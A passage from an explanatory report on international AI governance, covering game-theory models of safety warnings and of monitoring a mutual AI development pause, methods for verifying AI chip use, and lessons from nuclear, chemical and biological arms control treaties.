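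Firms remain rivals even when they get news instantly. In one of the paper's examples, two firms that always split the market evenly stop once the hazard reaches 0.3. If the more capable firm wins a larger share, they may continue until the hazard reaches 0.8.

Evidence of danger should encourage restraint, but publishing it can also reveal how advanced the sender is. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that can publish verified evidence of such a hazard. A rival that believes the warning sees more risk in hurrying. It also infers that the sender is probably ahead, because advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often, and this can make catching up seem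 worth the risk. In the model, laboratories with the most to lose from a rival's pursuit therefore withhold such evidence more often.

Suppose that 60 per cent of dangerous findings come from advanced laboratories, and that a rival speeds up after a report only if it sees at least a 40 per cent chance that the report came from one. When the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 3 units and a less advanced one loses 1. The burden of preparing a report is evenly distributed between 0 and 10 units. If a report is worth 2.3 units to the laboratory that publishes it, 8 per cent of advanced laboratories and 18 per cent of the others publish, and the rival speeds up after half of the reports. Raising the reward by 50 per cent increases the publication rates to 12 and 27 per cent, but the rival then speeds up after three-quarters of the reports.

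Ding shows that warnings can still reduce the expected risk of an accident, even after accounting for the pursuit they provoke, if a laboratory's only reward for giving them is the protection that others put in place. Subsidies can undo this benefit by paying for warnings that provoke more danger than they prevent. Adding a confidential channel can sharply reduce the pursuit that each public warning provokes. Ding models companies, and public records do not show whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's plans. A government warning a rival about a danger would face the same problem, and would do best to share evidence of the hazard while revealing as little as possible about the system that found it.

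## How much monitoring makes cheating on an AI agreement unprofitable?

Two states that have agreed to pause need a way to detect whether either secretly resumes. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a state always learns of its rival's advance after a fixed lag. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, detection is random, and states can make it more likely by spending more on monitoring. The paper can therefore examine how much monitoring is enough and whether both states would pay for it.

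### The floor and the ceiling

The game covers the decisions that two states, a leader and a follower, make at one review date during a pause. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, m, which the follower accepts or refuses. If the follower refuses, both race. If it accepts, each state pays for the monitoring and then chooses, without seeing the other's choice, whether to pause or to advance in secret.

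Without monitoring, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. As in the first table of games, C is the payoff from mutual pausing, R from mutual racing and S from pausing alone. T is now the payoff from a breakout that the other state does not answer in time.

If one state cheats, evidence turns up at random, at an average rate of m findings a month. The response window, w, is the number of months in which a finding still comes early enough to matter. The chance that nothing turns up in that time is e^(−mw), so the monitors catch a cheat in time with probability 1 − e^(−mw). The other state then restarts its own programme and both get R. A cheat who escapes gets T. Cheating does not pay if

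e^(−mw)T + (1 − e^(−mw))R ≤ C.

Subtracting R from both sides and taking logarithms gives the least monitoring that deters a breakout:

m ≥ ln[(T − R)/(C − R)]/w.

This floor rises if a breakout becomes more tempting or the window gets shorter. There is also a ceiling. If each unit of monitoring costs a state η, joining the agreement is worth C − ηm, and the state will join only if this is at least R:

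m ≤ (C − R)/η.

In the paper's example, both states have C = 2.5, T = 3.2, R = 1.0 and S = 0.6, the window is 12 months and η is 27. The floor is ln(2.2/1.5)/12, or about 0.032 findings a month, and the ceiling is 1.5/27, or about 0.056. An agreement is possible because the floor is below the ceiling. At the floor, monitoring reduces each state's payoff by 0.86, to 1.64, compared with 1.0 from racing.

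The floor is surprisingly low. A finding would take 31 months to arrive on average, and the monitors would catch a cheat in time only 32 per cent of the time. But a cheat can expect only 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is what it would get by keeping the agreement. With slightly more monitoring, cheating is a losing bet. The threat behind this is believable because a state that discovers a breakout gets 1.0 from restarting and only 0.6 from waiting. (The game has no other punishment, such as sanctions.)

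### Deterring a breakout and preventing one

At the minimum level of monitoring that makes cheating unprofitable, 68 per cent of attempted breakouts would still succeed. The agreement holds only because each state judges that a breakout is not worth the risk. A government that valued a breakout more than its rival had assumed would attempt one and would probably succeed.

Preventing breakouts costs far more than deterring them. To cut a breakout's chance of success to 10 per cent, the monitors would have to produce ln(10)/12, or about 0.19 findings a month, which is six times the floor. At the example's unit cost of 27, this would cost each state 5.2, but each gains only 1.5 from cooperating. If they spent all of that gain on monitoring, they would still catch only 49 per cent of breakouts in time. The unit cost would have to fall below 7.8 before both states would pay for the stricter standard.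 Deterrence may be enough if a successful breakout costs the other state some influence, but it is much less reassuring if a single breakout could lead to a loss of control.

### Why the agreement has a clock

During the pause, both states stop capability research, so the gap between them stays the same, but they keep installing chips. With compute doubling every six months, a follower that starts cheating a year into the pause has four times as much compute as it had on the first day, and reaches the leader's frozen level sooner. This shortens the response window and raises the minimum level of monitoring needed to make cheating unprofitable.

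| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff to each state after paying for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The least monitoring that deters cheating equals the most that states would pay for when the window has shrunk to 6.9 months, 18.9 months into the pause. Monitoring could still deter a breakout at month 24, but paying for it would leave each state with less than the payoff of 1.0 it gets from racing, so neither would agree to it. The capability gap stays the same throughout, so a government that watched only the gap would miss this change.

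The date depends heavily on the inputs:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| Both states do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader takes two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55 per cent of control in a race, instead of half | 10.8 |
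| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never possible |

With cheaper monitoring, cooperation lasts for as long as the game applies, which is until month 31.8 of a 36-month pause. After that, the scheduled restart would come before a breakout could succeed.

Matched safety research gives each state more to gain from cooperating, so it has less reason to cheat and will pay for more monitoring. In the paper's simulation, a 36-month pause carries a 2.3 per cent chance of catastrophe, which falls to 1.6 per cent if the follower does as much safety research as the leader. The paper applies the same proportional cut to the risk assumed in the game, which raises C from 2.5 to 2.6. Checking the safety research adds to the monitoring bill, but the agreement still lasts longer if the increase is less than 27 per cent.

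Rivals that are nearly equal have the least time to detect cheating. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. These rivals could still start an agreement if monitoring cost half as much. If they are also equal in capability, any secret advance immediately puts the cheater ahead, so an agreement is possible only if a small lead is not decisive. In the example, the agreement can last until month 12.4 if a decisive breakout takes 12 months of full-speed progress, but it cannot start if a breakout takes only six months.

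These dates matter for proposals such as the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China pause for five years, from 2035 to 2040.

### Weak points in the calculation

Nobody has measured the payoffs. They combine assumed costs and risks with assumed values for survival and strategic control, and the paper states that no evidence guides those two values. The conclusion is sensitive to the payoffs. If an unanswered breakout were worth more than about 3.9 instead of 3.2, the floor would be above the ceiling on the first day.

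The game also assumes less danger than the scenario that supplies the response window. In the game, the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both states pause and 40 per cent if both race, while in the scenario a race carries an 80 per cent chance. Too much or too little fear of a race can prevent this kind of agreement. At 80 per cent, a race is so dangerous that the leader's threat to restart is not believable at first. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, and the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months, but cooperation is then possible only until month 10.4. If the chance of catastrophe in a race is 28 per cent, the threat is believable from the start, but cooperation brings so little benefit that it lasts only until month 0.1.

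Another assumption is that being overtaken during the pause is itself decisive. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first, in month 39.6. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would gain nothing from its breakout.

The game assumes that every finding is true and that both states see it. Suppose instead that false alarms came about once every 31 months, the same rate at which the floor requires true findings. A 36-month pause would then have a 68 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, and each could restart the race. The cost η also excludes any secrets that a state loses to inspectors. If these losses raised the cost of each unit of monitoring by about three-quarters, the agreement could not start.

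Mutual racing remains an equilibrium even after both states have accepted monitoring. A state that expects its rival to cheat gets 1.0 by cheating too and only about 0.73 by pausing, before monitoring costs, because the monitors may miss the rival's cheating. In effect, monitoring turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. At the floor, a state should pause only if it is certain that the other will. It needs to be about 54 per cent sure halfway between floor and ceiling, and about 36 per cent sure at the ceiling. More monitoring than the floor therefore makes the agreement less dependent on trust, but uses up more of what the states gain from it.

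### What could supply the findings

Studies of AI verification mostly describe what a method can detect and do not estimate how many findings a month it would produce. The example still gives a rough target of a one-in-three chance of exposing a secret programme within a year. Three independent methods, each with a 12 per cent chance, would together come close, because 1 − 0.88³ is about 0.32.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI chips and divides the work into three tasks: keeping monitored chips to permitted uses, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding chips that are already hidden. The proposals focus mostly on monitored chips, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden ones to fail first.

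One of the eight is a full draft treaty, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the will to sign it. The draft measures a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary calculations that chips perform. It bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than some leading models needed in 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs need no approval.

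Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) must be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP but two years to perform 10²⁴, so a cluster too small to declare could not easily carry out a banned run.

### Counting the chips

The draft gives each state 120 days to register its clusters, listing the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips. States must update the register every 90 days and announce transfers 14 days ahead. Inspectors can use existing methods to check a register against the racks, but they also need to know whether it is complete.

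Public information identifies the companies that own 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, according to Epoch AI figures that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. Epoch AI had identified the buildings that house only 15 per cent of the chips, though it looked only for large buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the 4.5 million chips whose owners are not identified, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

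New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC dominates processor production, only three firms make high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Under the draft, monitors would track each chip from fabrication to installation, and production would stop wherever this tracking was impossible. China's growing domestic chip industry makes this harder, but Scher and colleagues still consider it feasible.

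The draft also allows a cap on how many chips the world makes each year. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the response window shrinks only because compute keeps growing, so a cap would directly affect how fast it shrinks.

### Inspectors, satellites and electricity meters

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) rate methods that the United States could introduce within about a year to check whether exported chips stay where they should. They rate on-site inspection as highly effective but intrusive, expensive and best kept for high-risk cases. Remote video is cheaper but less reliable. A newer method measures how quickly a chip responds to trusted servers in known locations. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick response shows that the chip is nearby. They also rate this method as highly effective, and it requires no site visit, but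 it provides little information while chips are in transit or storage.

They suggest combining these methods, for instance by using signal delays for continuous checks and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. Staffing is a constraint, since the US export control agency has a small budget and outdated technology even for its present duties. These checks only locate known chips, so they would not show that a state had trained a forbidden model in a permitted building.

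The draft treaty allows up to 20 challenge inspections of suspicious sites a year in each country. The host must grant access within 24 hours of the order, and officials may watch the site in the meantime. But ordering an inspection requires consensus on an Executive Council that at first consists only of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by having both countries verify compliance independently through their own intelligence services.

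Satellites can, without anyone's permission, reliably spot data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100s. This is mainly because such sites need cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of their size. At a tenth of that power, the equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open-source study, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. It also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state is trying, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think the largest would be difficult to conceal.

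Electricity records can support the satellite images where the utility cooperates. Unlike most commercial buildings, data centres draw power steadily day and night, but so do smelters and cryptocurrency mines. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates power monitoring as usable now for rough detection. But power monitoring cannot by itself distinguish AI training from climate simulation, and no published study gives its false-alarm rate. Without it, a government cannot tell how far to trust a finding, which is a serious gap if a finding is supposed to restart an AI race.

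### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors who know where the chips are must still tell permitted work from forbidden training. For billing, cloud companies already record much of the data this requires, including chip-hours and network use. Ansari reports that software trained on such data recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who try to disguise their workloads.

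The draft treaty would begin with inspectors on site, cameras, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of declared work to see whether the results match. Another option is to restrict the connections between chips, because training a model requires much more communication between them than running one. If these measures don't give enough assurance, the chips must be switched off.

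Meters built into the chips would reduce the number of inspectors needed, but they are not ready. Ansari cites an estimate that developing them would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take four more years for enough chips to have them. A three-year pause that began today would be over by then. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful about existing chips. They think adding such mechanisms to them could take one or two years once the technology exists and states are already tracking the chips.

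Equipment outside the chip could be ready sooner. In the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) conclude that states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after a few years of serious effort. In one of their schemes, network hardware produces a short code from all the data that passes through it. The code does not reveal the data, but it would not match if anyone later changed them. The inspected state then takes the original data to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and checked. Tests run there, and only the results leave. Harack and colleagues think developers could build the network hardware in as little as several months, but the cost and difficulty of using it on a large scale are unknown.

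*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops a similar idea, recording traffic between a whole data centre and the outside world. The record provides evidence about a declared site but cannot help find undeclared ones. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make AI rules credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. If so, the tools would reduce the security risk of being monitored, which the monitoring game leaves out.

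Progress on monitoring depends partly on government funding. *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, by tomsmilton, reports that in July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development.

### People who know

A secret programme needs staff, and any of them might report it. The draft treaty would protect employees, suppliers and officials who do, cancel contracts that forbid reporting, and offer whistleblowers and their families asylum. States could introduce these protections quickly because they require no new technology. Suppose 200 people know about a breakout and each independently has a 0.2 per cent chance of reporting it within a year. The chance that at least one does is 33 per cent, which alone would meet the target in the example. With 20 people, the chance is 4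 per cent.

The real chance that each person informs may be much lower in a state that punishes informers harshly, and these chances are not independent if everyone fears the same police. Harack and colleagues consider methods that rely on people useful as a parallel check but too unreliable to support an agreement alone.

### How better algorithms weaken the limits

A limit on compute limits capability only while the compute needed for a given capability stays constant. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute required to train a model of fixed ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take 10,000 in about two years, close to the smallest site that satellites reliably detect, and 1,000 in about four. The requirement can also drop suddenly, as it did when the transformer, the design behind today's language models,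 cut it by a factor of about seven.

States can lower a treaty's limits as training becomes more efficient, but the treaty then has to cover smaller sites and more owners. As the limit falls, counting new chips and monitoring declared ones become more expensive, but searching for hidden sites stops working. Starting with a strict limit gives states more time before they have to lower it. Among the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, the strictest bans on training begin at 10²⁴ FLOP and the loosest at 10²⁷. If efficiency kept improving threefold each year, a model that needs 10²⁷ FLOP today would need only 10²⁴ in a little over six years.

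Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well. Their draft prohibits work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as the design of more efficient AI chips. Approved training runs may use only methods on an agreed list. They estimate that the leading companies employ around 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them and keep track of where they work. Intelligence services would probably notice a large forbidden project, but a few people working on a new approach with ordinary computers would be much harder to find. If they succeeded, the existing limits could turn out to be too high.

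The limits on training also rely on a judgement from August 2025 that existing models could not do much to advance superintelligence by themselves. Models have become more capable since then. If models already in use can do a substantial share of AI research, monitors will have to check what those models are working on as well as whether anyone is training new ones. Scher and colleagues do not know how difficult that would be.

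## Why is arms control rare, and when has it worked?

Long before AI, governments had to decide how far to trust a rival's promises about weapons. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin described arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies. It can make war less likely, limit the damage if war comes, and cut the cost of preparing for it. Enemies can cooperate this way because they share an interest in avoiding accidents and waste.

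States seldom agree to limit their arms. In 2016 they spent about $2.7 trillion, or 2.2 per cent of world output, on their armed forces, and most armed without any agreed limits, according to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019).

### Arming for safety

States can end up in an arms race even if none of them wants more than it already has. Jervis (1978) argues in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that this happens because many of the ways a state protects itself make others less safe. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could seize German trade and colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet before the First World War, Britain saw it as a threat.

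The severity of this security dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether rivals can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Rivals can't tell attack from defence** | Doubly dangerous, because even peaceful states behave like aggressors | A milder dilemma, which comes closest to most of history |
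| **Rivals can tell them apart** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible and others get some warning | Doubly stable |

Leaders act on their beliefs about whether attack or defense has the advantage, and those beliefs can be wrong. In 1914 they expected attack to bring quick victory, although trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. The choice of weapons also affects whether states need to match each other's buildup. Land-based missiles can destroy each other in their silos, so each side has to respond when the other builds more. Submarine-based missiles are little use for destroying other submarines, so each side can decide how many it needs without matching its rival.

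AI does badly on the second condition, because the same chips can train a model that defends networks and one that attacks them. Nobody knows how well it does on the first. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI, a state whose rival cheated could still protect itself, and Jervis points out that such a state can safely wait to see what others do. Americans had a similar argument about the hydrogen bomb, in which opponents of a crash programme thought the United States could safely let the Soviet Union take a lead, while supporters thought this would almost certainly end in catastrophe.

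### Enough to check, too much to show

Coe and Vaynman think arms control is rare both because states fear secret cheating and because the inspections that could ease that fear can reveal too much. A state can let inspectors in to prove its honesty, but they also see other things, such as how well it defends a base or how few shells it has. An agreement therefore needs monitoring that reveals enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement.

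The following numbers are only an illustration of their model. Suppose that lasting peace is worth 10 to two states together, and that a war or an arms race would leave the monitoring state with 5 and the other with 3. These values cover the whole future, with a discount factor of 0.9. In any period the second state can spend 0.2 on a secret weapons programme, which has a 30 per cent chance of succeeding and would then raise its total to 8. The monitoring state won't accept less than 5, so the agreement can offer the other state at most 5, or 0.5 per period. If monitors detect an unfinished programme with probability τ, a state that cheats for one period can expect

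0.5 − 0.2 + 0.9 × [0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × (3τ + 5(1 − τ))].

This is no more than 5, the value of complying, if τ is at least 0.48.

If spies and satellites detect the programme only 20 per cent of the time, the agreement needs inspections. But the monitoring state could use what inspectors learn to fight better, and the inspected state could expel them and arm openly. Peace has to be worth more than these two options combined, which here requires that inspections raise the monitoring state's value from a conflict to no more than about 5.7. In the table, whatever the monitoring state gains in a conflict is assumed to be the inspected state's loss.

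| Gain in a conflict from each extra 10 points of detection | Least detection that deters cheating | Most detection that is safe to allow | Agreement possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48% | 100% | Yes |
| 0.1 | 56% | 92% | Yes |
| 0.2 | 70% | 56% | No |

The minimum rises because exposure weakens the inspected state's position. That state can then demand less from the agreement, so it has less to lose by cheating. The maximum comes from this exposure. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, it comes instead from the cost of monitoring, which Coe and Vaynman treat as negligible compared with the cost of an arms race.

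In their model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, an agreement would always be possible, even if a cheating state could quickly gain a decisive weapon. The monitoring state would see the weapons programme start and respond just as it would have without an agreement. This reasoning wouldn't fully apply to a joint AI pause. If a state's laboratories needed two months to restart, it would be worse off when its rival broke the pause than if it had never paused.

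### Palaces, battleships and missiles

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, but the United States invaded in 2003, largely to end them. To verify the suspension, inspectors would have had to search Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the Special Security Office, which both hid the weapons programmes and guarded his life. That access could have endangered him, because Washington was trying to help his opponents overthrow him and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with plotters. Iraq obstructed the inspectors mostly at such sites, and senior American officials concluded that it was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that the war would not have happened without this conflict between transparency and security. That is hard to establish, since Washington wanted Saddam gone and Iraq planned to resume its programmes once sanctions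 ended.

The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 restrained the building of large warships until the mid-1930s. They needed no inspectors, because battleships took years to build, mostly in the open, and spies and newspapers could count them. The same powers failed to limit aircraft and armies, because civilian factories could switch to making bombers and conscripts could quickly fill new units. Inspections might have solved this, but Britain refused them because ministers feared that France would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it if inspectors revealed how low British arms stocks were.

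Inspections became acceptable in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a class of land-based missiles that were too small and mobile for satellites to track. The United States first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", but dropped this demand when its officials realised that Soviet inspectors would then see American stealth technology. The final version gave access to a single production plant, where a sensor at the exit showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. Soviet leaders also decided that their generals' objections had more to do with hiding waste and incompetence than with protecting the country.

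Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these three settings account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. But they chose the cases for variety, so the evidence shows that the problem can block agreement in very different circumstances, but not how often it does.

### Weapons that look like ordinary goods

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, test a related theory on 24 military technologies, counting some more than once because they changed over time. They ask how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use it. Monitors have to inspect more closely when the two uses look alike, and close inspection exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used.

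| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian uses look different** | Best prospects: long-range missiles since 1970 | Limited or no inspections: warships, aircraft, tanks |
| **They look alike** | Intrusive inspections: nuclear and chemical technology | The "dead zone": cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology, satellites since 1970 |

The only agreement Vaynman and Volpe find in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which they consider badly flawed. Three attempts to ban anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989, partly because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Vaynman and Volpe did their own coding of the technologies and left out components such as microprocessors, which states have had little reason to limit.

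The superpowers failed to agree a freeze on missiles in 1964 but limited them in 1972, and the two papers explain the change differently. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe point out that American intelligence could already see Soviet launch sites in 1962 but couldn't tell the missile force from the space programme, because both used the same rockets and pads. By 1971 it could tell them apart, because only the missiles were in underground silos. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, keeping dangerous AI work physically separate from ordinary computing may do more for an agreement than better sensors would.

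### Four treaties

| Agreement | What it limited | How states checked | What a cheat could gain | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet and US-Russian strategic treaties | Numbers of long-range missiles, later also warheads | Satellites, later also inspections | Little, because each side could still retaliate | Decades of limits, until February 2026 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | The spread of nuclear weapons beyond five states | Inspections of civilian nuclear plants | A first bomb | Nine states have nuclear weapons |
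| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | All chemical weapons | Inspections of military and industrial sites | A terror weapon, but rarely victory | Members destroyed all declared stocks, but some attacks continued |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | All biological weapons | No inspections | Possibly a weapon of mass killing | The Soviet Union secretly built a huge programme |

The first strategic arms agreement, SALT I, relied on satellites for verification in 1972. The START treaty of 1991 added regular inspections, and New START, signed in 2010, allowed up to 18 a year and limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden ones would matter less. An AI agreement might likewise need less monitoring if it limited the speed of progress instead of banning it. But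 a hidden violation could matter more with AI, because a secretly trained model could speed up research on its successor, while extra warheads don't help design better ones.

New START failed for reasons that had little to do with detecting violations. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process in 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine. When the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Moscow had offered to keep the main limits, but Washington wanted a "better" agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). This fits the basic trade-off described in Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed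 Arms Control Negotiations*, in which both sides gain from a deal but each wants the best terms for itself.

The United States and Russia had no nuclear arms treaty left in September, when the Kremlin said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). Russian state media reported two hopeful signs in November, though neither limits any weapons. *В США допустили появление нового договора об ограничении вооружений* (RIA Novosti, 2026) quoted the American envoy to NATO as saying that a treaty with all the nuclear powers was possible. *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026) reported that Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin had agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks.

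The Non-Proliferation Treaty covers plants that can enrich uranium for either a power station or a bomb. Vaynman and Volpe think states accept inspections because nuclear plants are separate from most of the economy and armed forces, so inspectors learn little about either. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they also saw that inspections would give the Soviet Union less reason to attack. The treaty has had serious failures. Iraq hid a weapons programme while it was a member, and North Korea withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. Still, there are nine nuclear-armed states, far fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared there would be by the 1970s.

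Like uranium enrichment, the largest AI training runs need big, unusual sites. Coe and Vaynman contrast banning the production of bomb material, which is slow and takes place in a few large plants, with banning its conversion into bombs, which is a small job and easy to disguise. Removing an open-weight model's safeguards is more like converting the material into bombs. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's bargain would also be hard to copy. It let five states keep their weapons while the other members gave up the right to have any, and China is unlikely to accept a permanent second place in AI.

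Chemical weapons are a special case because few military units use them but the chemical industry is everywhere. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention visit commercial plants, following rules that companies helped shape to protect their trade secrets. American companies had a strong reason to cooperate, since exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year, according to Vaynman and Volpe's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Members finished destroying their declared stocks, more than 72,000 tonnes, in 2023. But Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013, and no member has used its right to demand a surprise inspection of another. AI companies, too, might accept inspectors in return for access to markets. But governments would see more to gain from cheating on an AI agreement, because they expect a great deal from AI, whereas armies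 had already found that gas seldom won battles.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government signed in 1972 and then expanded its biological weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make medicines and vaccines. Anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and a Russian president admitted the truth only in 1992. Members spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly to protect military and commercial secrets.

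This is the worst precedent for AI. A civilian programme hid a forbidden one, and tens of thousands of people worked in it, yet the secret did not fully come out for nearly two decades, which is also a reason not to rely heavily on whistleblowers. However, the convention had no checks on compliance, and an AI agreement could include them.

### Is AI in the dead zone?

In a 2025 chapter, Vaynman and Volpe call the idea of an international atomic energy agency for AI fundamentally flawed, because inspectors would need to see algorithms, training data and plans for using the models, and would learn about much of a country's economy and armed forces in the process. AI may also push other weapons into the dead zone. An uncrewed warship, for instance, could look just like a cargo vessel.

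Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies, which would agree to make military AI recognisable. Members might put digital watermarks in military systems or run them on special hardware, and refuse military technology to outsiders who didn't follow the rules. The cartel would work only if no member could keep a secret lead for long, the gain from cheating was limited, and the rules didn't expose company secrets. Vaynman and Volpe also assume that the first state to reach AGI couldn't use it to eliminate its rivals. If it could, the temptation to cheat would be too great for any agreement to hold.

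The chapter is mainly about telling military from civilian AI. That distinction matters less if the danger is loss of control, because an unsafe system is dangerous whether it belongs to an army or a bank. An agreement that banned all training above a certain size wouldn't require inspectors to work out what a model was for. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the 1930s, when states could have banned all motor vehicles to prevent anyone from building tanks. This would have been easy to check, but nobody wanted to give up cars and lorries. A limit on the largest AI models would require a smaller sacrifice, though the sacrifice grows as the economy comes to depend on them.

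The INF sensor is another reason for optimism, because it revealed only the answer to one question. The network recorders that Harack and colleagues propose for data centres would work the same way. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspector could help if both sides trusted it, but the CIA's use of the Iraq inspections shows why they might not trust it. Political conditions may be less of an obstacle than they look. An analysis in War on the Rocks finds that arms control is possible whether relations are tense or good, and that people often misunderstand the effects of violations. Vaynman's book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that changes of leadership and unrest at home can create opportunities for agreements, according to the New Books Network summary.

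Sceptics doubt that a hostile state would ever limit weapons it considers essential to its goals. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, adds that the US government tends to protect agreements by overlooking violations, and keeps to their "spirit" long after its opponents have stopped. If so, better monitoring may not deter anyone, because deterrence requires a government willing to act on what the monitors find. This would give another reason to doubt that a state would really restart an AI race.

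The speed of technical change may be the greatest difference between AI and nuclear weapons. The INF talks lasted, with a break, from 1980 to 1987, and the missiles changed little in that time. At the rate of efficiency gains that Scher and colleagues cite, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train at the start of such talks would take about 50 by the end. Training that was about as hard to hide as uranium enrichment when the talks began would by then be closer to work in a biological laboratory, which is much easier to hide.

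## What did states agree on nuclear safety after Chernobyl, and did it work?

A reactor accident harms the country that causes it as well as its neighbours, so one might expect governments to agree on nuclear safety more easily than on arms. Before 1986 they had agreed on very little. Binding international rules had long covered ships and aircraft, but a reactor stays in one country, and governments treated its safety as a domestic matter, according to a collection of legal studies, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006). (The IAEA is the International Atomic Energy Agency.)

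### What two days of silence cost

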